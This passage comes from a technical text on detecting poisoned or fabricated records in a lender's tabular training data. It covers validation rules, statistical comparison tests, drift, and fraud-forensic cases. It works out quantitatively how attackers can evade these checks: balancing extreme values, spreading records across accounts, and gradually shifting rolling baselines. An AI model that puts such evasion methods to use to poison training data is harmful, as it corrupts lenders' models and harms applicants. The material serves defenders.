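Software can run these rules whenever new data arrives. One example is TensorFlow Data Validation, the public version of the Google system described in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*. The user keeps a schema, a file that lists each column's type, its permitted values and whether it may be blank. According to TensorFlow's documentation, the library detects problems such as missing features, out-of-range values and wrong types.

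The library can draft the schema from an initial dataset, and a person then corrects it. If a later batch contains a new category, the library reports it and can suggest adding it to the schema. This helps when the lender has introduced a new type of loan, but an engineer in a hurry could also approve an attacker's value this way.

Deequ's rules resemble the automatic tests that programmers write for their code. A user declares, for example, that a column must be complete, that a start time must precede an end time, or that a combination of columns must be unique. A failed rule can produce a warning or an error, and a data producer can stop publication when a rule fails. Deequ can also train a small model to predict one column from others and measure how well the predictions match the actual values. On 845,000 fashion products, a model predicted the brand from the name alone with an F1 score,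 which combines missed and wrong predictions, above 97%.

Many of Deequ's rules test what share of the records comply. If the lender requires only 99% of incomes to be within the permitted range, the table would pass even if all 100 poisoned records contained impossible incomes. Some tolerance makes sense for accidental errors, but hard edits should allow no exceptions. The screener also needs to see which records failed. The 2018 version of Deequ reported the share that complied, and Schelter and colleagues listed easy access to the failing records as future work.

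Both tools were designed to catch errors. Schelter and colleagues mention software bugs, data loss and changes in what a column means. In their one demonstration with hostile users, Deequ monitored the share of controversial posts on Reddit discussion boards and marked days when it was more than three standard deviations above the previous mean. The spikes coincided with many deleted accounts, which the researchers took as a sign of trolling. Trolls don't try to keep this share normal, so the result is little evidence of how well Deequ would detect an attacker who does.

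In *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21*, Kuppala and Witcher (2026) announced that Google's TensorFlow Data Validation and several related libraries would receive only security and bug fixes, dependency updates and critical fixes from the community. New versions still appear, and DepScope's package listing, *tensorflow-data-validation* (2026), shows version 1.21.0 in June.

Deequ is in more active development. SourceForge (2026) lists version 2.0.16, released on 30 March, and Sonatype's *deequ* package page lists version 3.0.3. That version uses a rule language from Glue, Amazon's data-processing service, so a lender that already uses Glue may be able to use the same rules in both. For a table of 10,000 rows, a few dozen lines of ordinary code would do the same job.

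### How much a range rule limits the damage

A range rule restricts how far each poisoned record can pull a model that multiplies or averages feature values. The mean shows this most simply. If an attacker controls a fraction ε of the records, the clean mean is μ and the highest permitted value is b, the attacker can raise the column mean by at most

ε × (b − μ).

If a rule limits income to 300,000 dollars and the clean mean is 60,000, the 100 poisoned records can raise the mean by at most 2,400 dollars. Without a limit, a single income of a billion dollars would raise it by about 100,000.

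Logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no outcomes, gives each feature a weight and adjusts the weights in steps during training. Each record contributes (p − y)x to the adjustment of a weight, where p is the predicted probability of repayment, y is 1 for "repaid" and 0 for "defaulted", and x is the rescaled feature. Since p − y lies between −1 and 1, the size of the contribution is at most the size of x. An income of 300,000 dollars is 9.6 after rescaling, so the 100 poisoned records can together contribute at most 960 to a sum over all 10,000 records.

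Lowering the limit to 184,000 dollars, the upper limit from the rule on logarithms, roughly halves this to 496 but also flags about 13 honest applicants with high incomes. The limit applies to each record separately, so an attacker can compensate by adding more records or setting every value to the permitted maximum.

Capping large values helps decision trees much less. These models split applicants into groups by questions such as "is income above 80,000 dollars?" Incomes of 300,000 and 300 million dollars usually fall on the same side of every split, so capping the larger one barely changes the tree.

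A range rule can't separate a false value inside the range from a true one. Schelter and colleagues distinguish syntactic accuracy, which requires a value to belong to the permitted set, from semantic accuracy, which requires it to match the real world. If a product is red, the colour "blue" is syntactically accurate but semantically wrong. Similarly, if a loan applicant who earns 38,000 dollars enters 60,000, the rule will treat the entry exactly as it would treat a true income of 60,000. The lender needs a second source, such as a payslip or a tax return, to tell the two apart.

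## Comparison with a reference dataset

The made-up record that passed all eight rules looks ordinary on its own, but a hundred like it can change how often some values occur. A screener can look for that change by comparing the table with a reference dataset. Two-sample tests check whether two sets of values differ by more than chance would explain. A test's power is the probability that it flags a real difference.

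### Choosing the reference

An earlier snapshot of the same table is usually the easiest reference to get. It has the same columns, and last quarter's export has about as many rows as this quarter's. But applicants change between quarters, and an attacker who had access last quarter may have poisoned the snapshot too.

A second source, such as a payroll company or the tax office, allows a stronger comparison because the lender can match people one by one and see which records to question. A difference between two distributions shows only that something changed. Matching misleads when the two sources define income differently, for example if one counts it before tax and the other after. The sources may also not be independent. If a data vendor copied its incomes from the lender's own forms, the two will agree whatever the applicant wrote.

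Comparing a dataset with official totals is a good way to find added records. If the payments ledger contains 9,900 loans and the training table 10,000, the 100 extra rows need an explanation. Altered records can go undetected, because raising one loan and lowering another by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. National statistics are a weaker reference, since a lender's customers are rarely typical of the country.

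The lender can also check a small random sample by hand against the original documents. A sample of 300 of the 10,000 records has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 100 poisoned ones, but only a 26% chance if just 10 are poisoned. Forged documents would defeat this check. The sample is also too small to serve as a statistical reference, because the mean of 300 values typically varies by 0.058 standard deviations, nearly twice the shift in the next example.

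### Means, variances and tail counts

To compare two means, the screener divides their difference by its standard error, the amount by which the difference typically varies by chance:

z = (x̄ − ȳ) / √(s²/n + t²/m).

Here x̄, s and n are the mean, standard deviation and number of rows in the suspect table, and ȳ, t and m are the same figures for the reference table.

Suppose the attacker writes a value just above 3 in one column of the 100 poisoned records, and the screener knows the clean distribution exactly. The mean moves by about 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. Its standard error is 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the shift is about 3 standard errors. If the reference is instead a sample of 10,000 records, its chance variation raises the standard error of the difference to 0.014, and the shift is only about 2.1 standard errors.

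A difference of three standard errors would be convincing in a single column, but the loan table has 100 columns. With a cut-off of 1.96, which a clean column exceeds 5% of the time, about five clean columns would raise false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of columns, raising the cut-off to 3.48. The test then flags the poisoned column only about 32% of the time, or 9% if the reference is a sample.

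The attacker can avoid moving the mean by writing 3 in 50 records and −3 in the other 50, but this still raises the column's variance by 8%, to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 1.08. The screener can test for this with the ratio of the two variances, s²/t², which is close to 1 when nothing has changed. For normally distributed data, the ratio's standard error is about √(2/n + 2/m). If the reference is known exactly, this becomes √(2/n) = 0.014, so the rise is 5.7 standard errors.

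Counting extreme values works better still. If a share p of clean values lies above some limit, the screener expects np of them in n rows and compares the actual count k using

z = (k − np) / √(np(1 − p)).

About 13 of 10,000 clean values are above 3. The 100 values just above 3 raise the count to about 113, which is about 27 standard errors above the count expected in clean data.

| Comparison, in standard errors | 100 values at 3, exact reference | 100 values at 3, sample of 10,000 | 50 at 3 and 50 at −3, exact reference | 50 at 3 and 50 at −3, sample of 10,000 |
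|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 5.6 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Count above 3 | 27 | 8.8 | 14 | 5.7 |

The tail count is so effective because the poisoned records are 1% of the table but almost nine-tenths of the values above 3. The mean also includes the other 9,900 records, which mostly add noise. The tail count loses this advantage if the attacker chooses less extreme values. With 100 values just above 1, the count above 1 rises from about 1,587 to 1,671, an increase of only 2.3 standard errors.

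These standard errors assume normal data. In a column with a long tail, the variance differs much more between samples. For the lender's skewed incomes, the standard error of the variance is about 2.3% instead of 1.4%, so a rise of 8% is 3.5 standard errors instead of 5.7. Taking logarithms first helps, as it did with z-scores. A permutation test doesn't assume normal data. The screener pools both datasets, splits the rows at random into two new sets, recalculates the difference, and repeats this a few thousand times. If only 1% of the random splits produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation.

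### Comparing whole columns

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for any kind of difference between two numeric columns, so the screener doesn't have to decide in advance whether to look at the mean or the tails. It uses the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of values at or below each number x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|.

Because the test is so general, it loses most of its power against small amounts of poisoning. If clean values have the cumulative distribution F and poisoned values have H, a column with a poisoning fraction of ε has the distribution (1 − ε)F + εH. This differs from F by ε(H − F), and since both H and F lie between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed ε. So 1% poisoning moves the cumulative distribution by at most 0.01, however absurd the attacker's values are.

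When both datasets have 10,000 rows, chance produces a gap of about 0.019 or more 5% of the time, so 0.019 is the usual cut-off. The test flags the column with 100 values above 3 about 17% of the time and the column with the evenly split values about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for a clean column. After a Bonferroni correction for 100 columns, the chance of catching even the one-sided poisoning is below 1%. Without the correction, the cut-off falls to 0.01 only when each dataset has about 37,000 rows.

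For category columns, the usual choice is Pearson's chi-squared test. The screener makes a table with one row per dataset and one column per category, and works out the count E that each cell would have if both datasets had the same proportions. With O as the actual count, the statistic is

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E,

summed over all cells. For the 12 loan purposes, the 5% cut-off is 19.7.

The test's power depends heavily on how common the attacker's category is. If the reference contains 5 boat loans and the suspect table 105, the expected count E is 55 in both, and the boat cells alone add 91 to the statistic. If the poisoned records instead give "car" as the purpose, as 30% of honest applicants do, the count rises from 3,000 to 3,070. That adds little more than 1 to the statistic, too little for the test to detect the poisoning.

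Lenders often monitor their tables with the population stability index (PSI). It divides a column into intervals, commonly ten that each hold a tenth of the reference, and compares the share p of reference values in each interval with the share q of new ones:

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q / p).

Credit scorers commonly treat a PSI below 0.1 as little change and one above 0.25 as a large change. The 100 values above 3 all fall in the top interval and raise its share from 10% to 10.9%. This gives a PSI of about 0.0009, which is less than the 0.0018 or so that two clean samples of 10,000 produce by chance. Giving values above 3 their own interval raises the PSI to 0.02, still far below 0.1, even though that interval holds more than eight times its expected share. To reach 0.1 with ten equal intervals, an attacker would have to put about 1,250 records in the top one. If a lender's only comparison is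 a PSI report with every column below 0.1, the lender has therefore ruled out very little poisoning.

### Testing all columns together

Two tables can match in every column and still combine the values differently. For example, young applicants in one table may have implausibly long careers. Some checks on how columns vary together need no reference dataset, but having one lets a single test cover all 100 columns.

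One such test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a measure of similarity, called a kernel, that is 1 for identical records and approaches 0 as they move apart. The screener then calculates

MMD² = average similarity within the suspect table + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between them.

If both tables come from the same distribution, the three parts cancel apart from chance variation. If a fraction ε of the table is poisoned, the value is ε² times what it would be for a completely poisoned table, so at 1% it is only a ten-thousandth as large. A change in one column is also small compared with the variation in the others. In the loan table, the squared distance averages 200 between two clean records and 208 between a clean record and one with a single value of 3.

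A more intuitive method is to train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. The screener labels each record with the dataset it came from, trains the classifier on half the rows, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the datasets are alike and the same size, accuracy should be about 50%. At 1% poisoning, even a perfect classifier can reach only 50.5%, because 99% of the suspect table is indistinguishable from the reference. With 10,000 test rows, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so the best possible result is only one standard error above chance.

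The best-known comparison of these methods is *Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018). They altered two collections of small images by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing most of one class, and recorded how often each test detected the change. To their surprise, testing each dimension separately with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and a Bonferroni correction worked about as well as testing all dimensions together with MMD. They ran MMD on at most 1,000 images because it took too long on larger samples.

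Their best method ran the separate tests on the outputs of a trained image classifier instead of on the pixels. Its detection rate depended on how many images they had altered:

| Share of images altered | Detected with 1,000 images | Detected with 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 84% | 86% |

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit the 10% case better. Poisoning often involves a smaller fraction than that. They also say they did not design their approach to defend against worst-case attacks, because very different images can produce the same result when each is condensed into a few numbers.

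Unlike the other joint tests, which produce only one number, the classifier can also rank records by how confidently it assigns them to the new dataset. This ranking may matter more to a screener than the classifier's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues ranked images this way and found that those at the top helped to explain what had changed. With a table, a screener can read the top 50 records in a few minutes.

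### Comparing one contributor at a time

The comparisons so far have pooled rows from all sources. If the 100 poisoned rows all come from one broker who supplied 500 of the 10,000 rows, 20% of that broker's rows are poisoned. The mean of the poisoned column in the broker's rows is then 100 × 3 / 500 = 0.6, with a standard error of 1/√500 ≈ 0.045, so it is off by 13 standard errors, compared with 3 for the full dataset.

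In general, isolating a source with m of the n rows multiplies the z for the mean by √(n/m), which is √20 or about 4.5 here. This gain outweighs the effect of the extra tests, because comparing 20 brokers in 100 columns requires 2,000 tests but raises the Bonferroni cut-off only to 4.2. Even the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test becomes useful, because the gap can now be as large as 0.2 and the cut-off against the other 9,500 rows is 0.06.

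The lender can compare each broker's records with the rest of the table, so it does not need an outside dataset. The main weakness of this comparison is that honest brokers differ. One may specialise in farm loans and another in loans to students, and both would be many standard errors from the average. It is therefore better to compare each broker with its own earlier records and check whether its difference from the rest of the table has grown.

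The method also needs a trustworthy record of who supplied each row. The lender should take this from the login used for the upload, since a broker could enter any name in the spreadsheet. An attacker who controls several accounts can make the method less effective by spreading the poisoned records across them. If 20 brokers each supply five poisoned records, each broker's mean moves by 0.03, or 0.7 of a standard error, which is less noticeable than the shift in the whole table.

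### Drift as a false alarm

Most differences between two unpoisoned tables have ordinary causes. If wages rise by 3% in a year, the lender's mean income goes from 60,000 to 61,800 dollars, a shift of 7.2 standard errors if the reference mean is known exactly. One hundred poisoned incomes of 135,000 dollars raise the mean by 750 dollars, less than half as much.

Data distributions can vary by place as well as over time. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses American census records from 2014 to 2018 to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars, and treats each state as having its own distribution. A lender that expands from Ohio into California should expect nearly every numeric column to change.

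Two datasets can differ even when they supposedly come from a random split. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has separate training and test images, which researchers had assumed were interchangeable. Rabanser and colleagues found that the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. If both sets came from the same distribution, the probability of a difference at least this large (the p-value) would be 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference was real but did not harm the classifier.

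Researchers have since tried to raise an alarm only when a shift damages predictions. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested 15 existing detectors on 14 datasets, seven of them tables such as records of credit-card defaults and hospital readmissions. They called a shift benign if it lowered a model's accuracy by at most 4.8 percentage points. A detector based on MMD caught at least 91% of the batches in six of the seven harmful shifts, but it also raised an alarm on practically every batch in five of the seven benign ones.

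Nguyen and colleagues' method briefly retrains part of a tabular foundation model to change its predictions on a new batch while keeping them correct on a small set of trusted, labelled records. If both are easy to achieve, the new batch probably differs from the trusted data. This method gave the best balance of those tested, but it still raised false alarms on almost every batch of one bank's marketing data. Nguyen and colleagues exclude adversarial inputs from its scope. It also ignores the new batch's labels, so it could not detect false labels on records with ordinary features.

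A screener can distinguish some drift from poisoning by looking at how a column has changed. A 3% rise in everyone's wages raises the median income by about 1,700 dollars. The 100 false incomes of 135,000 dollars raise the median by only about 280 dollars, and most of the change is among the highest incomes. Wage growth should also appear among most brokers' applicants, whereas an attacker can only change the records they have access to.

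Removing known drift before testing helps. The lender can raise last year's incomes by the published rate of wage growth and compare the new table with the result. If that rate is wrong by half a percentage point, the adjusted mean is off by 300 dollars, or 1.2 standard errors, which is small enough for the other comparisons to remain useful.

An attacker can exploit drift detection. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how injecting records during a stable period can trigger a false alarm, and how injecting them during a real change can slow the model's adaptation. If a lender automatically discards its old data after every alarm, a broker could choose when that happens by injecting records.

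### Contaminated references and slow poisoning

Two-sample tests measure differences between datasets, so they miss poison that is equally common in both. An attacker who has supplied 1% of the records every quarter since the table began causes no difference between quarters. If last quarter's table contained 50 poisoned records and this quarter's contains 100, the difference in means is half of what it would be against a clean reference.

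The tests also can't show which of the two tables is poisoned. If the old table was poisoned and the attacker has since stopped, the count above 3 falls from 113 to 13, and a screener who trusts the old table may look for a fault in the new, clean one. The best way to find out which is wrong is to compare both with data from a different source, such as payroll records.

A rolling reference is particularly vulnerable to gradual poisoning. Suppose the lender compares each quarter's mean income with the previous quarter's and triggers an alarm if they differ by more than three standard errors, about 1,060 dollars. An attacker who raises the mean by 350 dollars each quarter has about a 2% chance of triggering the alarm each time. After two years, the mean is 2,800 dollars, or 8 standard errors, above its value in the first snapshot. If incomes are capped at 300,000 dollars, the attacker needs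 fewer than 120 false records in a table of 10,000 to do this.

Keeping the first snapshot as a second reference would reveal the shift, but two years of wage growth at 3% would add another 3,650 dollars to it. The lender would still have to correct for this drift before attributing anything to an attacker.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) demonstrated slow poisoning on network traffic in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. They studied a detector that learned normal traffic patterns on an American backbone network and then looked for floods of malicious traffic. On clean data it missed 4% of the attacks. Adding an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links during the preceding week raised the miss rate to 24%. In what they called the boiling frog strategy, the added traffic instead grew gradually over three weeks, and an increase of only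 5% a week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection.

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast such a baseline can move. Their detector keeps the mean of its accepted records and accepts a new one if it lies within a fixed distance, the radius, of that mean. If it remembers only n records, each injected record can move the mean by at most 1/n of a radius, so i records can move it by i/n radii. If it remembers everything, each new record counts for less than the one before, and the limit is

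ln(1 + i/n).

With n = 10,000, an attacker must inject 30,000 records to move the mean by three radii in the detector with limited memory, and about 191,000 in the one with unlimited memory. But a detector with unlimited memory also adapts very slowly to legitimate drift.

Both calculations assume that every new record comes from the attacker. If the attacker supplies only a share ν of them, the honest records keep pulling the mean back. The further it has moved, the harder they pull, and the two forces balance at an expected shift of

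ν / (1 − ν)

radii, however long the attack lasts. At 5% this is 0.053 radii, at 20% it is 0.25, and at 50% it is a whole radius. The result requires a clean start, and it assumes that the detector never rejects honest records. If it may reject up to 1% of them before the operator resets it, the limit at 5% rises to 0.063. Experiments with real web traffic agreed closely with the theory.

This is a stronger guarantee than most defences against poisoning offer, but it is measured in radii, and a radius is large when a table has many columns. To accept 99.9% of clean loan records, the radius would have to be about 12 standard deviations. An attacker with 5% of the records could then move the mean income by as much as 0.64 standard deviations, or 16,000 dollars. Kloft and Laskov's result is a reason for the lender to limit each broker's share of new records, but the lender also needs range rules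 for single columns.

A trusted sample that never enters the rolling baseline provides a further check. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested gradual poisoning of detectors that retrain on incoming signals. Once the attack exceeded a certain size, the researchers could not poison the model without triggering an alert, either on the injected data or on a clean validation sample. A lender can similarly set aside a few hundred verified records and check after every update that the new limits still accept them.

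### Tests with a secret key

An attacker who knows which test the lender uses can design records that pass it. Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks* using the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the values of both datasets together and checks whether one of them tends to rank higher. They compared a million values from a normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 3) with a million fakes, each either −15 or 15. The low fakes balanced the high ones, so the test found no significant difference (p = 0.99).

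A ratio of variances would have exposed these fakes, because their variance is 25 times too large. Cheng and colleagues propose a more general remedy, in which the defender passes both datasets through a random polynomial before each test and keeps the polynomial's coefficients secret. Squaring, for example, turns both −15 and 15 into 225, far above almost all the genuine squares, so the fakes no longer balance each other. An attacker may know the method but not the coefficients.

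The experiments used nine polynomials of up to the fourth degree and combined the nine p-values into one. Each simulation drew 50 genuine values and 50 fakes, with the fakes placed 0.5 to 3 standard deviations from the mean on both sides, and each distance was simulated 1,000 times. The combined p-values stayed near zero for the fakes, while genuine samples were largely unaffected. Because all nine tests use the same data, a lender would have to find the right cut-off for the combined p-value by testing cut-offs on clean samples.

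The polynomials work less well when the fakes are very far out, and their degree needs to be chosen with care. The test always detects the fakes after an even-degree polynomial, which sends both groups to the same side, but detects none after an odd-degree one, which leaves the groups at opposite extremes.

A larger limitation is that every value in the suspect samples was fake. At 1% poisoning, 99% of the transformed values are still clean, so no polynomial can move the cumulative distribution by more than 0.01, and secrecy adds no power to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Secrecy is more useful for tail counts, because an attacker who doesn't know whether the lender counts incomes above $110,000 or $135,000 can't place records just below the limit.

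The secret can also leak if the attacker can query the model before its training is complete, which Cheng and colleagues assume can't happen. Someone who can submit records and then watch whether the model's answers change may learn which records the test accepted. Drawing new coefficients before every test makes this information less useful for the next one.

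## Signs of invented, copied or edited rows

Some made-up records contain traces that a screener can find without a reference dataset. People favour certain digits when they invent numbers, and simple programs spread values too evenly or generate columns independently of each other. Most tests for these traces come from investigations of scientific fraud.

The cases in this section concern research integrity, and none was an attack on a model. Someone who fabricates a study often invents whole columns, whereas the 100 poisoned records make up only 1% of the loan table, so several of the tests are weaker at detecting them.

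### Uneven last digits

Uneven last digits can be a sign of invented counts, as the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) explains in *Check Rightmost Digits for Uniform Distribution*. Three counts of the same radioactive sample might be 5179, 5118 and 5134. The leading digits depend on the sample, but the last is practically random, so in a large set of counts each digit from 0 to 9 comes last about equally often. People who invent counts have to get the leading digits right and give the last ones little thought. In one ORI case, a researcher's notebook contained both invented and genuine counts, and only the invented ones had significantly uneven last digits.

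Suppose one broker supplied 500 loan applications, each with a credit-card balance in whole dollars. If the last digits are random, each should occur about 50 times:

| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records (O) | 31 | 47 | 55 | 66 | 48 | 34 | 52 | 71 | 53 | 43 |
| (O − 50)² / 50 | 7.22 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 5.12 | 0.08 | 5.12 | 0.08 | 8.82 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

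The bottom row adds up to a chi-squared statistic of 28.3. A clean column exceeds 16.9 about 5% of the time and 27.9 about 0.1% of the time, so the screener has good reason to ask the broker for the card statements. It is best to choose suitable columns in advance, because a Bonferroni correction for testing all 100 columns would raise the cut-off to 29.7, and the test would then miss this column.

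The test is valid only if the last digit carries no information and nobody rounds. If 100 of 500 honest applicants rounded their balances to the nearest ten dollars, about 140 values would end in 0 and the statistic would be about 180, far higher than for the invented balances. *Legal Defenses to the Use of Data Digits to Identify Fabricated Data*, by Walter and Richards, points out that ORI also assumes fabricators don't choose these digits at random.

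One way to check the first assumption is to run the test on undisputed data of exactly the same type, as *Statistical analysis of numerical preclinical radiobiological data* recommends. That study compared the notebooks of ten researchers in one laboratory. One researcher's last digits were unevenly distributed, and too many of that researcher's values ended in two equal digits, such as 33. By chance, about 10% of values should end this way.

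The same researcher had counted cell colonies in sets of three dishes. In 690 of 1,343 sets, one count equalled the set's rounded average, compared with 109 of 572 sets counted by others. Someone who wants a particular average can write it down as one count, then choose one count above it and one below. A lender that gets three valuations of each house could look for the same pattern if it knows how often genuine valuations produce it.

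Checking last digits is much less useful when most of the rows are genuine. If only 100 of the broker's 500 balances were invented, with the same last-digit pattern as in the table, they would add about 1 to a statistic that averages 9 in clean data. In the full loan table, those 100 records would add less than 0.1.

### First digits and Benford's law

Benford's law concerns the first digit instead. It gives the share of values that start with the digit d as

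log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

which is 30.1% for 1 and falls to 4.6% for 9. The law arises when values spread fairly evenly over several powers of ten on a logarithmic scale. On such a scale, the stretch from 1 to 2 takes up 30.1% of the distance from 1 to 10.

*Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) lists the conditions for using Benford's law. The values should ideally range from 1 to 100,000, without much rounding or truncation, and there should be at least 250 of them. The law doesn't apply to normally distributed columns.

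The lender's incomes don't meet these conditions, since nearly all of them lie between 16,700 and 184,000 dollars. Only about 7.5% of honest incomes start with a 1, and about 18% start with a 5, compared with 7.9% under the law. In 10,000 clean records, the shortage of 1s alone would add about 1,700 to the chi-squared statistic, and the test flags anything above 15.5. Applicants' ages and interest rates are just as unsuitable. Employer size might work, since it ranges from one person to hundreds of thousands.

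Even on suitable data, the result can depend on which test is used. In *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law*, one version of the chi-squared test was good at flagging data with known problems, but another version was not, and a z-test was insensitive.

### Too little spread and missing correlations

Invented values often vary too little. Suppose 100 made-up records in one upload have a standard deviation of 0.5 in a column rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Their variance is 0.25 instead of 1, which is more than 5 standard errors too low, given a standard error of 0.14. The same records would lower the full table's variance by less than 1%, or about half a standard error. Honest brokers' uploads also differ, so the comparison should be between brokers with similar applicants.

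Batches can also be too similar. Crone and Green describe a psychology paper whose groups had quite different means but almost identical standard deviations. Only 0.015% of simulated samples had standard deviations that similar. In normally distributed data, the standard deviation of 100 values typically varies by about 7% between samples. If five uploads of 100 records each had standard deviations between 0.996 and 1.004, the probability of their being that close by chance would be about 1 in 100,000. This calculation assumes that the uploads are independent, and it doesn't apply to a column with a cap, which makes the standard deviations of genuine data more alike.

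Someone who invents data one column at a time can easily overlook how the columns relate. If higher earners normally ask for larger loans, a batch in which income and loan amount are unrelated is suspicious. The check compares the correlation in the batch with that in genuine data of the same kind. According to *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, clinical trial monitors make similar comparisons between hospitals and also look for repeated measurements that agree too closely.

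Invented averages can be arithmetically impossible. If the lender records the average number of whole days late over 12 payments, the average must be a multiple of 1/12. Rounded to two decimal places, it can be 2.25 or 2.33 but not 2.31. Crone and Green describe this check, called GRIM, for means in published papers. It requires whole-number inputs and a known count. With two decimal places, it stops working above about 100 inputs because every average is then possible.

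*Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019) compared several of these methods on data from the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word that may spell a different colour. It used 21 genuine datasets and 28 that participants had fabricated. The performance of variance and correlation checks ranged from fairly good to excellent, but digit tests did no better than chance.

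On the other hand, *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* reports near-perfect detection using digit frequencies. The researchers had 100 genuine tumour samples, made 50 fake ones, and trained a model on labelled examples of both. A lender rarely has examples of its attacker's records to train on, so the Stroop result is probably a better guide to how well digit tests would work for a lender.

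### The mileage data

In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration before filling in a form instead of afterwards. One of their studies used odometer readings reported by 13,488 customers of an American car insurer. In 2021, Data Colada, a blog about research methods, examined the data with a group of anonymous researchers.

The main variable was miles driven, the reported odometer reading minus an earlier one. For the first car on each policy, the values were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles, with 1,313 customers between 40,000 and 45,000, 1,339 between 45,000 and 50,000, and none above that. In comparable British data, most people drive a moderate amount and few drive very little or very far.

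A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can compare a column with a flat distribution. Here it found no significant difference (p = 0.84), although the column has so many values that a gap of about 1.2 percentage points between the cumulative distributions would have been significant at the 5% level. Flatness is suspicious only in a quantity that should have a peak, since application numbers and days of the month are roughly flat in genuine data. A z-score check would have flagged nothing, because no value in a flat column is more than 1.73 standard deviations from the mean.

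Customers had written their readings on paper, and people often round large numbers. The earlier readings included many multiples of 100 and 1,000. In the new readings, these multiples were no more common than other numbers, as would be expected from a random number generator. To check for this, a lender can compare the share of round incomes in an upload with the share in other uploads whose incomes were collected the same way. Genuine incomes taken directly from a payroll system would also be unrounded.

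The earlier readings showed signs of copying. For the first car, 6,744 readings were in one font and 6,744 in another. Among customers with four cars, 22 had readings in the first font, and each had a near twin in the second whose four readings were all higher by less than 1,000 miles. Sorting by the fourth car's reading put 20 of the 22 pairs in adjacent rows. A plain text export would have removed the fonts, so it can be worth asking for the original spreadsheet.

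Data Colada concluded that someone had generated all the new readings and copied many of the earlier ones with small changes. The data could not show who did it. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes one of the paper's authors as saying that in July 2021 he and two others asked the journal to retract it.

The evidence was strong partly because so much of the file was invented. Suppose 60% of the lender's honest incomes are multiples of 1,000 dollars and none of the 100 poisoned ones are. The share in the full table falls to 59.4%, a drop of only 1.2 standard errors. The search for near duplicates doesn't have this weakness, because two matching records stand out however many honest records the table contains.

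### Trials submitted to Anaesthesia

Summary statistics can look normal even when the records contain obvious copies. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) examined 526 trials submitted to the journal, where he was an editor. He had a spreadsheet of individual patient data for 153 of them.

| What Carlisle could examine | Trials | Trials with false data | Trials he judged fatally flawed |
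|---|---|---|---|
| Individual records | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Summaries only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

The two groups are not directly comparable. At first, he asked for spreadsheets only from trials that had raised suspicion. From 2019, the journal routinely requested them from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts. About 43% of the 137 spreadsheets from this later period contained false data, so suspicion of particular trials probably explains little of the difference. His definition of false data also included impossible values and wrong calculations, some of which may have been honest mistakes, and he describes his judgements that trials were fatally flawed as opinion.

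Carlisle used colour to highlight repeated values and plotted the columns in their original order to look for repeated sequences. He also examined last digits and the digits after the decimal point. In one spreadsheet of 536 rows and 91 columns, he noticed copied segments only after sorting the rows by age, height and weight. In another, he did not notice repeated sequences until the fourth revision of the paper. The authors then explained that a medical student had made up the data. He found only by reviewing their spreadsheets together that three other trials shared some patients, whose age, height or weight had changed from one trial to the next. A lender should therefore search for copies across brokers as well as within each broker's upload.

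Short repeated sequences also occur by chance. If a column has 50 equally common values in random order, there is about a 15% chance that some sequence of five values occurs twice in 10,000 rows. For a sequence of eight, the chance is about one in a million. These figures don't apply if the table is sorted or if related records, such as those of a household, are next to each other.

Carlisle also tested whether the average age, height and other starting characteristics differed too much or too little between treatment groups to be explained by chance. In 61 of the 73 trials with false data, the result was unremarkable (p > 0.01). Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, confirm mathematically that it is extremely difficult to prove fraud from such summaries without knowing how the characteristics correlate. A screener who combines results across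 many columns of a loan table has the same problem, because treating correlated columns as independent can make an ordinary table look impossible.

### A trial dataset made with GPT-4

In November 2023, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that they had used the language model GPT-4 to generate data for a fictitious trial. The data falsely favoured one kind of corneal transplant over another. Hanson reports in *AI’s data fakery is ‘scary’, but the problem is already huge* that *Nature* asked the researchers Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu to examine the dataset. They found that patients' names did not match their sex, and they found no link between vision before and after surgery.

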